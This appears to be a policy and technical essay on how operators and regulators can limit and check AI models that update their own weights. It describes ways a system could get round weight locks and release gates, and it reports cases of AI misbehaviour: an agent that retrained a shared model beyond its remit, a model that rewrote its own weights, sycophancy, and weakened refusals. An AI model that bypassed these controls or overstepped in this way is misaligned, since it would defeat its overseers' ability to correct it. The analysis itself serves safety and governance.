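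The third reply is that a learning system can correct its faults sooner. An operator who sees an agent misbehave in an unfamiliar situation can retrain it within hours, which may be more robust than adding another line to its instructions. Cursor's engineers did something like this when Composer learned to make invalid tool calls. But nobody has compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment, and the LessWrong post itself says it is unclear whether methods that teach agents new skills quickly will teach good behaviour equally well. Faster correction also helps only with faults that somebody notices. The users and engineers of a coding assistant soon notice broken code, but they may never ask it a question that would reveal it no longer refuses requests it should.

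## Ways to limit and check an update

Users won't notice all the damage that updates do, so it is safer to limit updates beforehand and check each one before release. Safeguards range from locking all the weights to restoring an old checkpoint after something has gone wrong, but none protects against every failure.

### Read-only weights

The strictest limit is to allow no updates. The operator stores the weights where the system can read but not change them, and gives the system no training tools. People can check the stored file by comparing its hash with the hash of the tested checkpoint. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it would almost certainly differ if even one weight had changed.

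Neither withholding training tools nor making the weight file read-only is enough by itself. A system without training tools could still edit its weights directly, as Fan and colleagues' model did. A read-only file protects only the stored weights. A program copies them into memory to run the model, and anything that can write to that memory can change the running model while the file and its hash stay the same. The program could also add an adapter as it loads the untouched file. The operator therefore has to control the software that runs the model as well as the file.

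These measures confirm that the system is running the weights people tested, but it may still improve by using records of past attempts in its prompt. With internet access, it could also train a second model on a rented computer. To prevent that, the operator has to restrict the system's network access and spending, which would also rule out some legitimate jobs.

### What a reset leaves behind

Resetting a model after each task lets it learn during the task and still start the next one from the tested weights. The reset has to restore everything that training changed, which can include more than the weights. For example, many optimizers keep a running average of recent gradients. If that average isn't reset, gradients from the previous task will influence the first updates on the next one.

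Even a complete reset of the model leaves other things in place:

- Logs record what the system read, tried and concluded, and a later copy may find them in its working folder.
- An adapter that someone saved for debugging can go straight back into the model.
- The training data, such as practice problems or scored attempts, can produce the same update again.
- The task's own outputs, such as code, documents and messages, stay in use, and some of them may affect how the system runs.

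Operators who reset an agent can easily overlook its training data. Because gradient steps are arithmetic, training from the same starting weights with the same data and update rule gives nearly the same result. Suppose an agent spends Monday learning a company's private query language, and the operator resets it that night. If Tuesday's agent can open Monday's training folder and has the same training tools, it can repeat the training without redoing the work that produced the data. In that case, the reset slows the accumulation of skill but doesn't prevent it.

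Deleting all the records would solve this, but investigators need them after an accident. A reasonable compromise is to keep logs and training data where people can read them but later copies of the system cannot. That doesn't work for the outputs, because producing them was the purpose of the task.

### Updates confined to an adapter

An operator who wants to keep what the system learns can put all of it in a removable adapter. The operator then knows which tables of weights the update affects and how many numbers it contains.

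Those limits don't apply to behaviour, since even a rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment.

The size limit also disappears if the operator merges each adapter into the main model, replacing W with W + BA, and then trains a new adapter. A rank-1 correction can only add multiples of one list of numbers to the rows of a table. Two such corrections together can have rank 2, and 4,096 of them can change a table with 4,096 rows and columns in any way. Merging avoids the extra computation of running the adapter separately, but to keep the size limit, the operator has to save the original weights and count all the merged adapters as one update.

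### A cap on distance from the tested checkpoint

Another limit is a maximum distance between the current weights and the tested ones. The usual measure is

d = √( Σ (θ_i − θ_{0,i})² )

where θ_{0,i} is the value of weight i in the tested checkpoint. If a gradient step would take the weights beyond the cap, the program shrinks the total change until it fits.

A small change in a model's weights can cause a large change in its behaviour. For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts y = uvx, with u = 0.01 and v = 400, so that y = 4x. Raising u to 0.02 moves the weights by only 0.01 but doubles every prediction. Swapping the two values moves the weights by about 566 but changes no predictions. The same can happen in large networks, because they also multiply weights together across layers.

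The operator could instead cap the change in behaviour, using the KL divergence that Paula and colleagues measured on a fixed set of questions. This is closer to what people care about, but an average can hide a rare change. Suppose an update has no effect on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000 but produces a divergence of 5 on the remaining one, which might contain a phrase that an attacker planted. The average is 0.0005, below almost any cap. One proposal is to enforce the limit during use, by running the tested checkpoint beside the updated model and switching to it when the two diverge too far on a job. Running both models on every job might take too much compute.

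A cap on weight changes also has to limit the total distance from a fixed version of the model. If each update may move the weights by 0.01 from the previous version, 200 updates can move them by 2 in total when they all go in the same direction. If the updates went in random directions, the total would be only about 0.14. A constant reward tends to push the weights in a consistent direction, so the operator shouldn't count on the smaller figure.

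Test scores can drift in the same way. A rule that lets each version score half a point lower than the last allows a drop of 20 points over 40 updates. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for medical devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparing it with the original catches slow drift, while comparing it with the last version catches a sudden loss that earlier gains would hide.

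### A release gate

A release gate controls which updates reach users, though it doesn't limit the training itself. A program tests the updated model on held-out cases, meaning cases not used in training, and a person then approves or rejects the update. If nobody can bypass the gate, every version in use has passed those tests.

A model that passes a safety test may still comply with some harmful requests. If it refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, the operator can be about 95 percent confident that it complies with fewer than 1 percent of similar requests. A model that complies with one in 10,000 would pass the same test 97 percent of the time, and a popular product may quickly receive 10,000 such requests.

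Small chances of a mistake also add up over many updates. Suppose the gate wrongly passes 1 percent of harmful updates, and training produces 200 harmful updates over the life of the system. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the gate stops all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87 percent. To bring this down to 5 percent, the gate could miss only about one harmful update in 3,900. At Composer's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, 200 updates take about six weeks. If only one update in ten were harmful, it would take almost 14 months to produce 200 harmful ones.

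Human approval helps if the reviewer catches faults that the tests miss. A reviewer who independently stops 90 percent of the harmful updates that pass the tests cuts the combined miss rate to 0.1 percent, and the 87 percent falls to 18 percent. But a reviewer who sees only the test scores adds almost nothing, because those scores are already good. Reviewers need time to use the model, and their doubts have to influence the decision to release it. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite the doubts of some expert testers.

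Real misses often share a cause, so they aren't always independent. If a gate has no test for flattery, it may pass every sycophantic update. In the extreme case, suppose all 200 updates have the same fault, and there is a 1 percent chance that the tests can't detect it. The chance that any harmful update passes is then only 1 percent, but in that case all 200 pass.

The gate becomes weaker if a training loop can adjust a rejected update and resubmit it until it passes, because the loop is then, in effect, searching for problems the tests can't detect. Allowing each edit only one test, as Fan and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

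### Reusing the same test

A test loses value with repeated use even if the model never trains on it. Suppose 200 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 80 percent, and the operator tests each on the same 400 questions. Chance alone makes the scores vary, typically by about 2 points in either direction. If the variations are independent, the best of the 200 will score about 85 percent. An operator who picks that version will wrongly believe it is 5 points better.

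If the next round of training starts from the model that scored best, the process favours models that happen to suit those 400 questions. Engineers can unintentionally make this worse by studying the failures and adjusting the training to fix them. The scores keep rising but become steadily less informative about how the model will perform on new cases.

The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider how they will prevent this when they plan to use the same test data several times. It also recommends keeping test data independent of training data and generally collecting it at different sites. Another precaution is to report only whether an update passed. Each result then carries at most one bit of information, so 200 of them reveal much less about the test than 200 detailed score reports. New test cases for every update would be better still, but they are expensive when each one requires a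 patient's records and a doctor's diagnosis.

### Rollback

If a bad update gets through the gate, the operator can restore the earlier model exactly, provided someone has kept its checkpoint. Storage is rarely an obstacle. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 900 checkpoints, or about six months of updates at Composer's pace, would need around 49 terabytes.

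Rollback can't undo what the model did before anyone noticed the fault. It also gets harder the longer the fault goes unnoticed, because every checkpoint saved since the fault appeared may contain it. The operator has to work out which version was the last good one, and loses everything useful the model has learned since.

The restored model will probably learn the same fault again if the data and reward stay the same, as Composer probably would have with its invalid tool calls. An operator who rolls back a model should therefore pause updates until someone has found the cause. The FDA's list of questions also includes whether a manufacturer will have criteria for rolling back an update. It makes sense to set these criteria beforehand, because during an incident people can easily find a reason to wait for more data.

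### The FDA's change control plans

Regulators have a similar problem with products that change after approval. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs new authorization for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

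The plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and installing the update, with pass marks set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps this structure.

A plan can include updates that software installs automatically, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". For these updates, the FDA suggests setting clear boundaries on what can change. It recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. Different hospitals may receive different versions if the plan explains which local conditions justify this. If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause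 outside the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and not install the update. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorized plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can respond by seizing the device or seeking an injunction.

One of its hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original. In one scenario, the new model meets both conditions, and the manufacturer installs it without a new application.

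In the other scenario, the retrained model performs as well as before and can also predict instability before it begins, which nobody had planned. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability and has to submit a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The example doesn't cover a manufacturer who installs the same model without mentioning the new ability. The manufacturer was also lucky to notice the ability, since the planned tests measured only false alarms and sensitivity.

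### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as recruitment tools and many medical devices. Before such a system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

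Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the time of the first conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, which explains the rule, the assessment must also have covered the change.

Article 15(4) requires developers of these systems to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. For example, a recruitment tool that rarely shortlists older applicants will produce few records of older people doing well in the job. If the tool then retrains on those records, it may rank older applicants even lower.

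Much of this does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, took effect on July 27, 2026. It left these three provisions unchanged but postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 43 is in a different part of the Act and has formally applied since August 2, 2026, according to the dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, but there is little to assess until the high-risk requirements apply.

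Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect do not have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether continual weight updates would count as a design change.

The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan itself. Under the AI Act, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that currently involve outside assessors, and providers assess the others themselves. "Approved in advance" can therefore mean that a company has approved its own plan. The provider also decides how broadly to describe the expected changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, calls this a strategic choice because it determines who has to carry out later reassessments. A broad description saves work, but one vague enough to cover almost anything makes the exemption useless as a safeguard.

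Even a well-defined change to one AI system can cause problems in others that use its output. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses AI systems from several companies. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk. A second uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The first company retrains its model on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly people. But the other two systems were validated with the old estimates, and the alarm system may now perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Each company has followed the rules, but no single assessment covers how the three systems work together.

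### Approving changes to a general model

Approval in advance works for the intensive care software because people can say what might change and how to measure it. The software has one job, and two numbers describe most of its performance. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and training it for one of them can affect others. According to CERRE, such systems also generally lack a first assessment tied to a defined purpose, which the AI Act relies on as a starting point.

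The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend, in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Lawfare, 2025), notes that some laws, including the AI Act and California's SB 53, use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which rules apply. That amount becomes a poorer guide to ability if the model keeps improving through use after release. Audits go out of date for the same reason, as in the CodeBot example. If every user's copy learns separately, there could eventually be as many models to regulate as there are users.

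Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer builds a model that does not discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurance. After an insurance agent has used it for some time, the model learns to discriminate illegally, although nobody intended this. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent probably had no way of detecting it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns. Rules that focus on a developer's internal practices instead of its models would have a similar gap, since they mostly cover what happens before release.

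Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might monitor models continuously, examine individual users' copies, or regulate how developers let their models change. Monitoring every copy could seriously invade people's privacy. Wilf-Townsend stresses that all this is speculative, that learning from use may be little more than better memory, and that it is unclear whether rules could permit some kinds of change and forbid others.

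Regulating how models change seems the most practical of these options, since most of the limits above already work that way. A regulator could approve a procedure that specifies which weights can change, what data the system can learn from, how far it can move from a tested checkpoint, and when it resets. An inspector can verify each condition without predicting what the model will learn. But the approval covers only the procedure, not the resulting behaviour, so each update must still pass a check before it takes effect, and that check can test only for problems someone has thought of.

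A task-limited system is easier to approve in advance if its outputs are also narrow. A patient monitor that can only sound an alarm cannot help anyone build a weapon, whatever it learns, so testing the alarm covers most of what could go wrong. A coding agent may also have only one job, but if it can run commands and use the internet, it can act on any ability it gains, including those not covered in any plan.

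## Which updates a ban on self-improvement would forbid

A regulator who approves a procedure for changing a model has to decide which changes to allow, and so does a designer who wants to ban self-improvement. "It must not improve itself" could mean at least four things:

- Frozen weights: no weight may change once the system is in use.
- Fixed algorithm: weights may change, but the learning algorithm that changes them may not.
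- No carry-over: the system may learn during a task, but no gain may outlast the task.
- Outside start: people and fixed scripts may update the system, but it may not start or design its own updates.

Applied to the main kinds of updating, they give these results:

| Mechanism | Frozen weights | Fixed algorithm | No carry-over | Outside start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for one problem, then a reset | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
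| Fast weights, reset after each input | Forbidden, unless they count as "state" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reinforcement learning on one problem, then a reset | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Online fine-tuning | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Self-initiated update | Forbidden | Allowed, with standard training methods | Forbidden, unless a reset follows | Forbidden |

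The frozen-weights rule forbids nearly all of the updates and the fixed-algorithm rule allows nearly all of them, so neither separates a puzzle adapter from an agent that retrains itself. The other two rules do, and they differ mainly on whether online fine-tuning is allowed. Several of the table's entries are debatable.

### Frozen weights and the word "state"

An inspector can check the frozen-weights rule by comparing the weights with the tested checkpoint, but whether a system complies can depend on what its stored numbers are called. Some fast weights perform the same computation as a form of attention, and engineers usually call the numbers that attention stores "state" or a "cache", which the rule allows to change.

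Drafters could try to cover every number that changes as the system reads and that affects its later outputs. That would include the keys and values an ordinary Transformer stores, so the ban would forbid nearly every language model in use. A frozen model with 8 billion weights typically stores about 74,000 of these numbers for each token. After 110,000 tokens it holds about 8.1 billion of them, more than it has weights.

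Adapters raise a similar problem. The script that trains an adapter for an ARC puzzle doesn't change the original weight matrix W, so a lawyer could argue that no weight has changed. But the model computes with W + BA, and its outputs change just as they would if someone had edited W. Cursor could argue that it doesn't change weights either, because it replaces frozen checkpoints and never alters a running one. The table is based on the assumptions that adapters count as weights and that replacing a checkpoint counts as a change.

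Even with those fixes, the rule does not restrict memory files, which were the larger source of improvement in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues.

### A fixed algorithm with a free choice of data

The fixed-algorithm rule is close to Arbital's description of a known-algorithm agent. TTT-Discover complies with the rule. It adjusts how strongly it favours high scores as training goes on, but by a method its designers wrote beforehand. SIA breaks the rule because a language model picks the training algorithm during the run.

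An agent that retrains itself by standard methods also complies with the rule, as Irregular's agent did. The line y = ax + b shows how little the rule limits. Suppose the current model has a = 2 and b = 1, and someone wants a = 50 and b = −7. They can train on two points from that line, (0, −7) and (1, 43), repeating the ordinary gradient step with a small learning rate until the loss is almost zero. Only one straight line passes through both points, so training brings a and b close to the desired values. The algorithm never changes, and the choice of data determines the resulting model. Large networks are less predictable, but an agent that picks its own training data still has a great deal of control over what it becomes.

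The rule would limit little unless it also fixed the loss and the source of the data. Direct editing, in which a model rewrites its own weights, is harder to classify. Fan and colleagues' model did this using its own reasoning in place of a standard learning algorithm, and it devised different kinds of edit in different sessions. It makes most sense to forbid such edits, since nobody knew the method in advance.

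### Yudkowsky and Christiano on self-modification

In the discussion beneath Arbital's page on known-algorithm agents, people already disagreed about whether the algorithm is the right thing to hold fixed. Christiano saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems designing and building AI. Researchers already use powerful computational tools for AI work, and he expected the tools to improve until human involvement no longer helped. Depending on what the tools are like, they could give people either more control over the resulting systems or less. Christiano could not see how self-modification changes the problem if people can control an agent that doesn't modify itself.

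Christiano thought the real difficulty might be that an AI could be very good at designing more capable AI and much worse at making it controllable. That would be just as bad if the designer and the design were separate systems, so the problem has little to do with whether an AI is improving itself. Refusing AI's help with design would mean building inefficient AI and persuading the whole world to accept it, which Christiano considered hopeless unless people became convinced that the situation was extraordinarily dire. If an AI designs successors that nobody wanted, people have already lost control of it.

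Yudkowsky replied that AI-designed algorithms would very probably help "not at all" with alignment and control. One precedent was Eurisko, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program, which achieved some self-improvement but left all the control problems to Lenat. Yudkowsky granted that one can define gradient descent as self-improvement, but said that people still understand the algorithm afterwards. On this view, the ban is useful in one situation, where known algorithms and a huge amount of computing are enough to reach advanced AI and a large organization can give up AI-designed improvements without falling behind a smaller rival.

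Christiano's answer narrowed the disagreement. Christiano argued that people can test whether a new design is more capable, but may need human judgement to tell whether it is easier to control, so humans could keep a comparative advantage in control work. That is still far from "not at all". Christiano also conceded that many more rounds of design, with failures cascading from one to the next, would make control significantly harder, and that keeping the same designs for longer can help. Christiano saw this as one more way to gain a little safety by giving up efficiency.

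Later experiments give each side some support. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning ordered by people weakened their models' refusals, and nobody has shown that the same amount of self-generated training does more damage. This fits Christiano's view that who makes a change matters less than whether people can control the result. But the claim that people have already lost once an AI acts on its own seems too strong for present agents. Irregular's agent overstepped in a fairly small way while trying to fix a bug. The mistake became serious because the change persisted and reached everything that used the shared model. A ban on such updates would help keep small failures of control from becoming serious, even if it prevented none of them.

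Another commenter asked how to classify an agent that keeps finding better features and training itself on them. The fixed-algorithm rule allows such an agent, but Yudkowsky's defence of the rule gives much less support for allowing it, because that defence relies on people monitoring the AI's thoughts through representations that are "reasonably transparent and known". Every deep network learns its own features, and researchers can interpret only some of them, so by that standard a long training run is a problem whether a person or the AI starts it.

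### Learning that ends with the task

The no-carry-over rule applies to what remains after a job, whatever algorithm produced it. It covers memory files, since a file of lessons from past jobs is a gain that outlasts those jobs. But an assistant that records a client's account codes will also do next month's invoices faster. It is hard to say whether that is a gain in capability or just a stored fact, and a strict version of the rule would forbid both.

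The rule must exempt the task's ordinary product, such as a proof or a faster program, even when it makes the next task easier.

The rule doesn't limit learning during the task. AlphaProof's specialist copy can train for 500 TPU days on one theorem and its variants, and then the operator can discard it. Another system could become far more capable than it was in testing, do harm, and reset on schedule. The rule also depends on how the operator defines a task, since defining it as "run the accounts department" would allow years of learning. The rule therefore needs Arbital's definition of a task, with limits on time and effort that people set before the work begins.

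### Who starts the update

The outside-start rule is closest to what most people would mean by a ban on *self*-improvement. It forbids what Irregular's agent did but allows Cursor's five-hour cycle, because the company's engineers design that process and its software runs it.

The rule would not limit how much developers can improve a model. If each update made a model 0.1 percent better on some measure than the version before, then after 900 updates, about six months at Composer's pace, it would be 1.001⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5 times as good on that measure. Real gains would probably shrink over time, but the rule would allow them to continue at the same rate.

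It is also unclear what counts as designing an update. SEAL writes the text it trains on, while a program decides when and how to train. Since the data can largely determine the result, writing the data looks like designing the update. But that standard would also cover reinforcement learning on a single problem, where the model trains on its own attempts, and AlphaProof, where a language model writes the practice theorems. In all these cases, people choose how to score the results. Drafters could let a system produce training data as long as it controls neither the objective nor how results are checked. SEAL would currently meet that condition, but not if the model also wrote the questions that decide its reward.

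Having a person start every update takes a lot of human time. In a comment on Arbital's page on task-directed AGI, Christiano objected that asking people about every medium- or long-term decision soon becomes impractical. He described an agent that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise follows the instructions it predicts the person would give. Such an agent would retrain itself whenever it predicted that its operators would want it to. Yudkowsky worried that strong optimization in such designs could find a proposal that people would approve by mistake and that would kill them. A release gate has a milder version of this weakness, since a search over many updates may find one that passes by mistake. Fixed scripts avoid the need for constant approval without leaving the decision to the system.

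### Separating the learner from the worker

Another way to keep a system out of its own training is to separate the system that learns from the system that does the work. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) bases a general picture of AI on this separation.

Drexler describes existing AI systems as products of research and development that provide services, such as language translation, by performing tasks. Developing new services is also a task, and AI can increasingly perform it. AI technology could then improve faster and faster across many separate systems, without any one agent rewriting itself. Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services and contrasts it with the single, goal-pursuing mind that studies of superintelligence usually imagine.

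The word "intelligence" covers both the ability to learn and the competence that results from learning. A person has both in one brain, but Drexler argues that in software "learning and competence are separable in principle and practice". One service can train a translator without serving customers, and another can run a frozen copy that doesn't improve as it translates. New capabilities therefore don't require self-modification. Drexler expects strongly self-modifying agents to lose their usefulness even as they become easier to build, because they would probably appear in a world that already had superintelligent-level services.

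Cursor's arrangement is close to this, with a frozen model in use while a training program works on its replacement. Irregular gave one agent both the job and the means of retraining. If a separate service had controlled training, the agent could still have repaired the application's software or asked that service for a better model, and someone could have refused the request. For an ARC puzzle, an operator can also have one service train the adapter and another use it. Training and use are much harder to separate with fast weights, because the model learns from the text in the same pass in which it reads it.

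Separating learning from use restrains each part of the system but doesn't limit how much the whole can improve. Drexler expects progress to accelerate and acknowledges that the services model has ample risks, including the chance that AI services help someone build a dangerous agent. A separate learner can also still learn the wrong things. OpenAI trained GPT-4o's April 2025 update apart from the model in use, yet users' ratings seem to have helped make the updated model sycophantic.

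### A combined rule

None of the four rules is enough alone, but together they could allow a task-limited system to update its weights under these conditions:

1. People fix the update rule, the loss and the source of the training data before the task begins.
2. A person or a fixed script starts every update.
3. People set a budget of time and computation that the system cannot raise.
4. When the task ends, software restores everything the updates changed in the model and the optimizer.

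This allows all three mechanisms in the table that end in a reset. It forbids self-initiated updates, and it also forbids online fine-tuning because nothing may carry over. Developers could still train a new version, but they would have to test it as a new system. Without that requirement, a company could call each of its 900 checkpoints a new system and continue updating as before.

Drexler holds that optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. That seems right for a task with a fixed success criterion, such as proving a theorem, but for an open-ended task, such as speeding up a program, the bound has to come from the budget.

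The rule still permits danger within a single task. Testers can look for it by running the update procedure with the full budget. This works well if capability rises smoothly with computation, as it did when AlphaProof searched without training. Reinforcement learning with yes-or-no rewards can be much less regular, because the weights don't change until an attempt succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and the budget allows 25,600 attempts. The chance of at least one success is

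1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁵⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.23

A single test run therefore has a 77 percent chance of showing no learning, although nearly a quarter of the runs in actual use would produce some. With ten test runs, the chance that none shows learning falls to about 8 percent.

Even a small budget can allow some harm, since training on a single prompt weakened refusals in Antonelli and colleagues' experiments. The combined rule mostly limits accumulation, so operators would still have to restrict what the system can do during the task, for example by limiting its tools and network access.

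The rule also makes systems less useful. An agent that spends two hours every morning relearning a company's private query language loses 500 hours over 250 working days. Written notes could save most of that time. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, replaying records with frozen weights did almost as well as the best combination of replay and training. If that result holds more widely, banning persistent weight updates would make systems only slightly less useful, as long as notes are allowed. But a rule that exempts notes no longer bans all improvement from one task to the next, only improvement stored in a form people can't read. That may be the more sensible aim, but inspectors would still have to check the notes, since notes weakened refusals in Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

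Steven Byrnes's argument challenges the exemption for notes. If inventing entire new fields of knowledge requires continual weight updates, written memory cannot replace them. The combined rule allows weights to change, so the conflict is over how long the changes last. A new field may take years to develop, each idea depends on earlier ones, and nobody can describe the result at the start. A research project could comply by declaring the whole effort one task with a ten-year budget, but then the reset would hardly limit anything.

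Byrnes may be wrong. Human scientists pass on much of a field in writing, and a frozen model with enough text might do the same. But students need years of study before they can use that writing, and the closest thing to study in a model is training. Developers could train a new version on the field's results every few months and test it as a new system. Research would probably go more slowly than with an agent that never stops learning, though nobody knows by how much. A system that only fixes one program doesn't face this problem.

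### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US legislators now face the same problem of definition. In November 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, posted "Ban RSI" on X, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece critical of his approach. RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A day earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The outside-start rule allows this AI-assisted development if people start the training runs and design the updates.

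Casar wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the next Congress. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a broader bill that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September. That bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. It uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

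Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) identifies a system's capacity to modify its own functions as one of these traits. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the same trait in the sponsors' section-by-section summary as a warning sign, which sounds milder than a ban, but Reason and Roll Call both describe a prohibition.

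If a system's functions are whatever it computes, every gradient step modifies them, and the trait could cover all five mechanisms in the table. If the system itself must decide to make the change, the trait covers only updates it initiates. The word "capacity" makes the trait broader than any of the four readings, which restrict what a system does, not what it could do. Qwen3.5-27B is frozen in ordinary use, but Fan and colleagues showed that it can rewrite its weights when given access to them and a Python session. It is unclear whether it has the capacity without that access, and a developer would need to know this before publishing the weights.

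Reason quotes another of the six traits, the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". This could cover a coding agent that trains other models but never changes its own weights. The bill treats AI that designs AI much like AI that modifies itself. Christiano also saw no distinction between the two, but thought that giving up AI help with designing AI was hopeless in most circumstances. The bill's sponsors say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already develop.

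Two other provisions affect updates indirectly. One is the definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, which includes any system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Test-time training is often an easy modification. A few minutes of it per puzzle, with voting, more than doubled an 8-billion-parameter model's ARC score. That gain is too narrow to meet the definition, but regulators would have to judge a frozen model partly by what it could do after brief training.

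The bill would also pause work on advanced systems. According to Stan, the sponsors' summary defines these as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token. The largest TTT-E2E model has 3 billion weights and was trained on 164 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/3,000 of the threshold. The pause would therefore not cover fast-weight research at that scale.

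A model could also cross the threshold after release if later updates count towards the total. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights trains on 5 billion tokens every five hours. By the same estimate, each five-hour cycle takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so the updates would add 10²⁵ operations in a little under two years.

The penalties make these ambiguities more serious. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases, and Reason says the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who schedules a nightly fine-tuning job would want to know whether the model or the engineer is legally the one modifying the model's functions. In September, Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass. A narrower bill may have a better chance, but its drafters would have to choose a definition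 of self-improvement. A ban on self-initiated updates would mostly not affect the AI-assisted research that METR measured, while a ban on AI-driven research would cover systems whose own weights never change.
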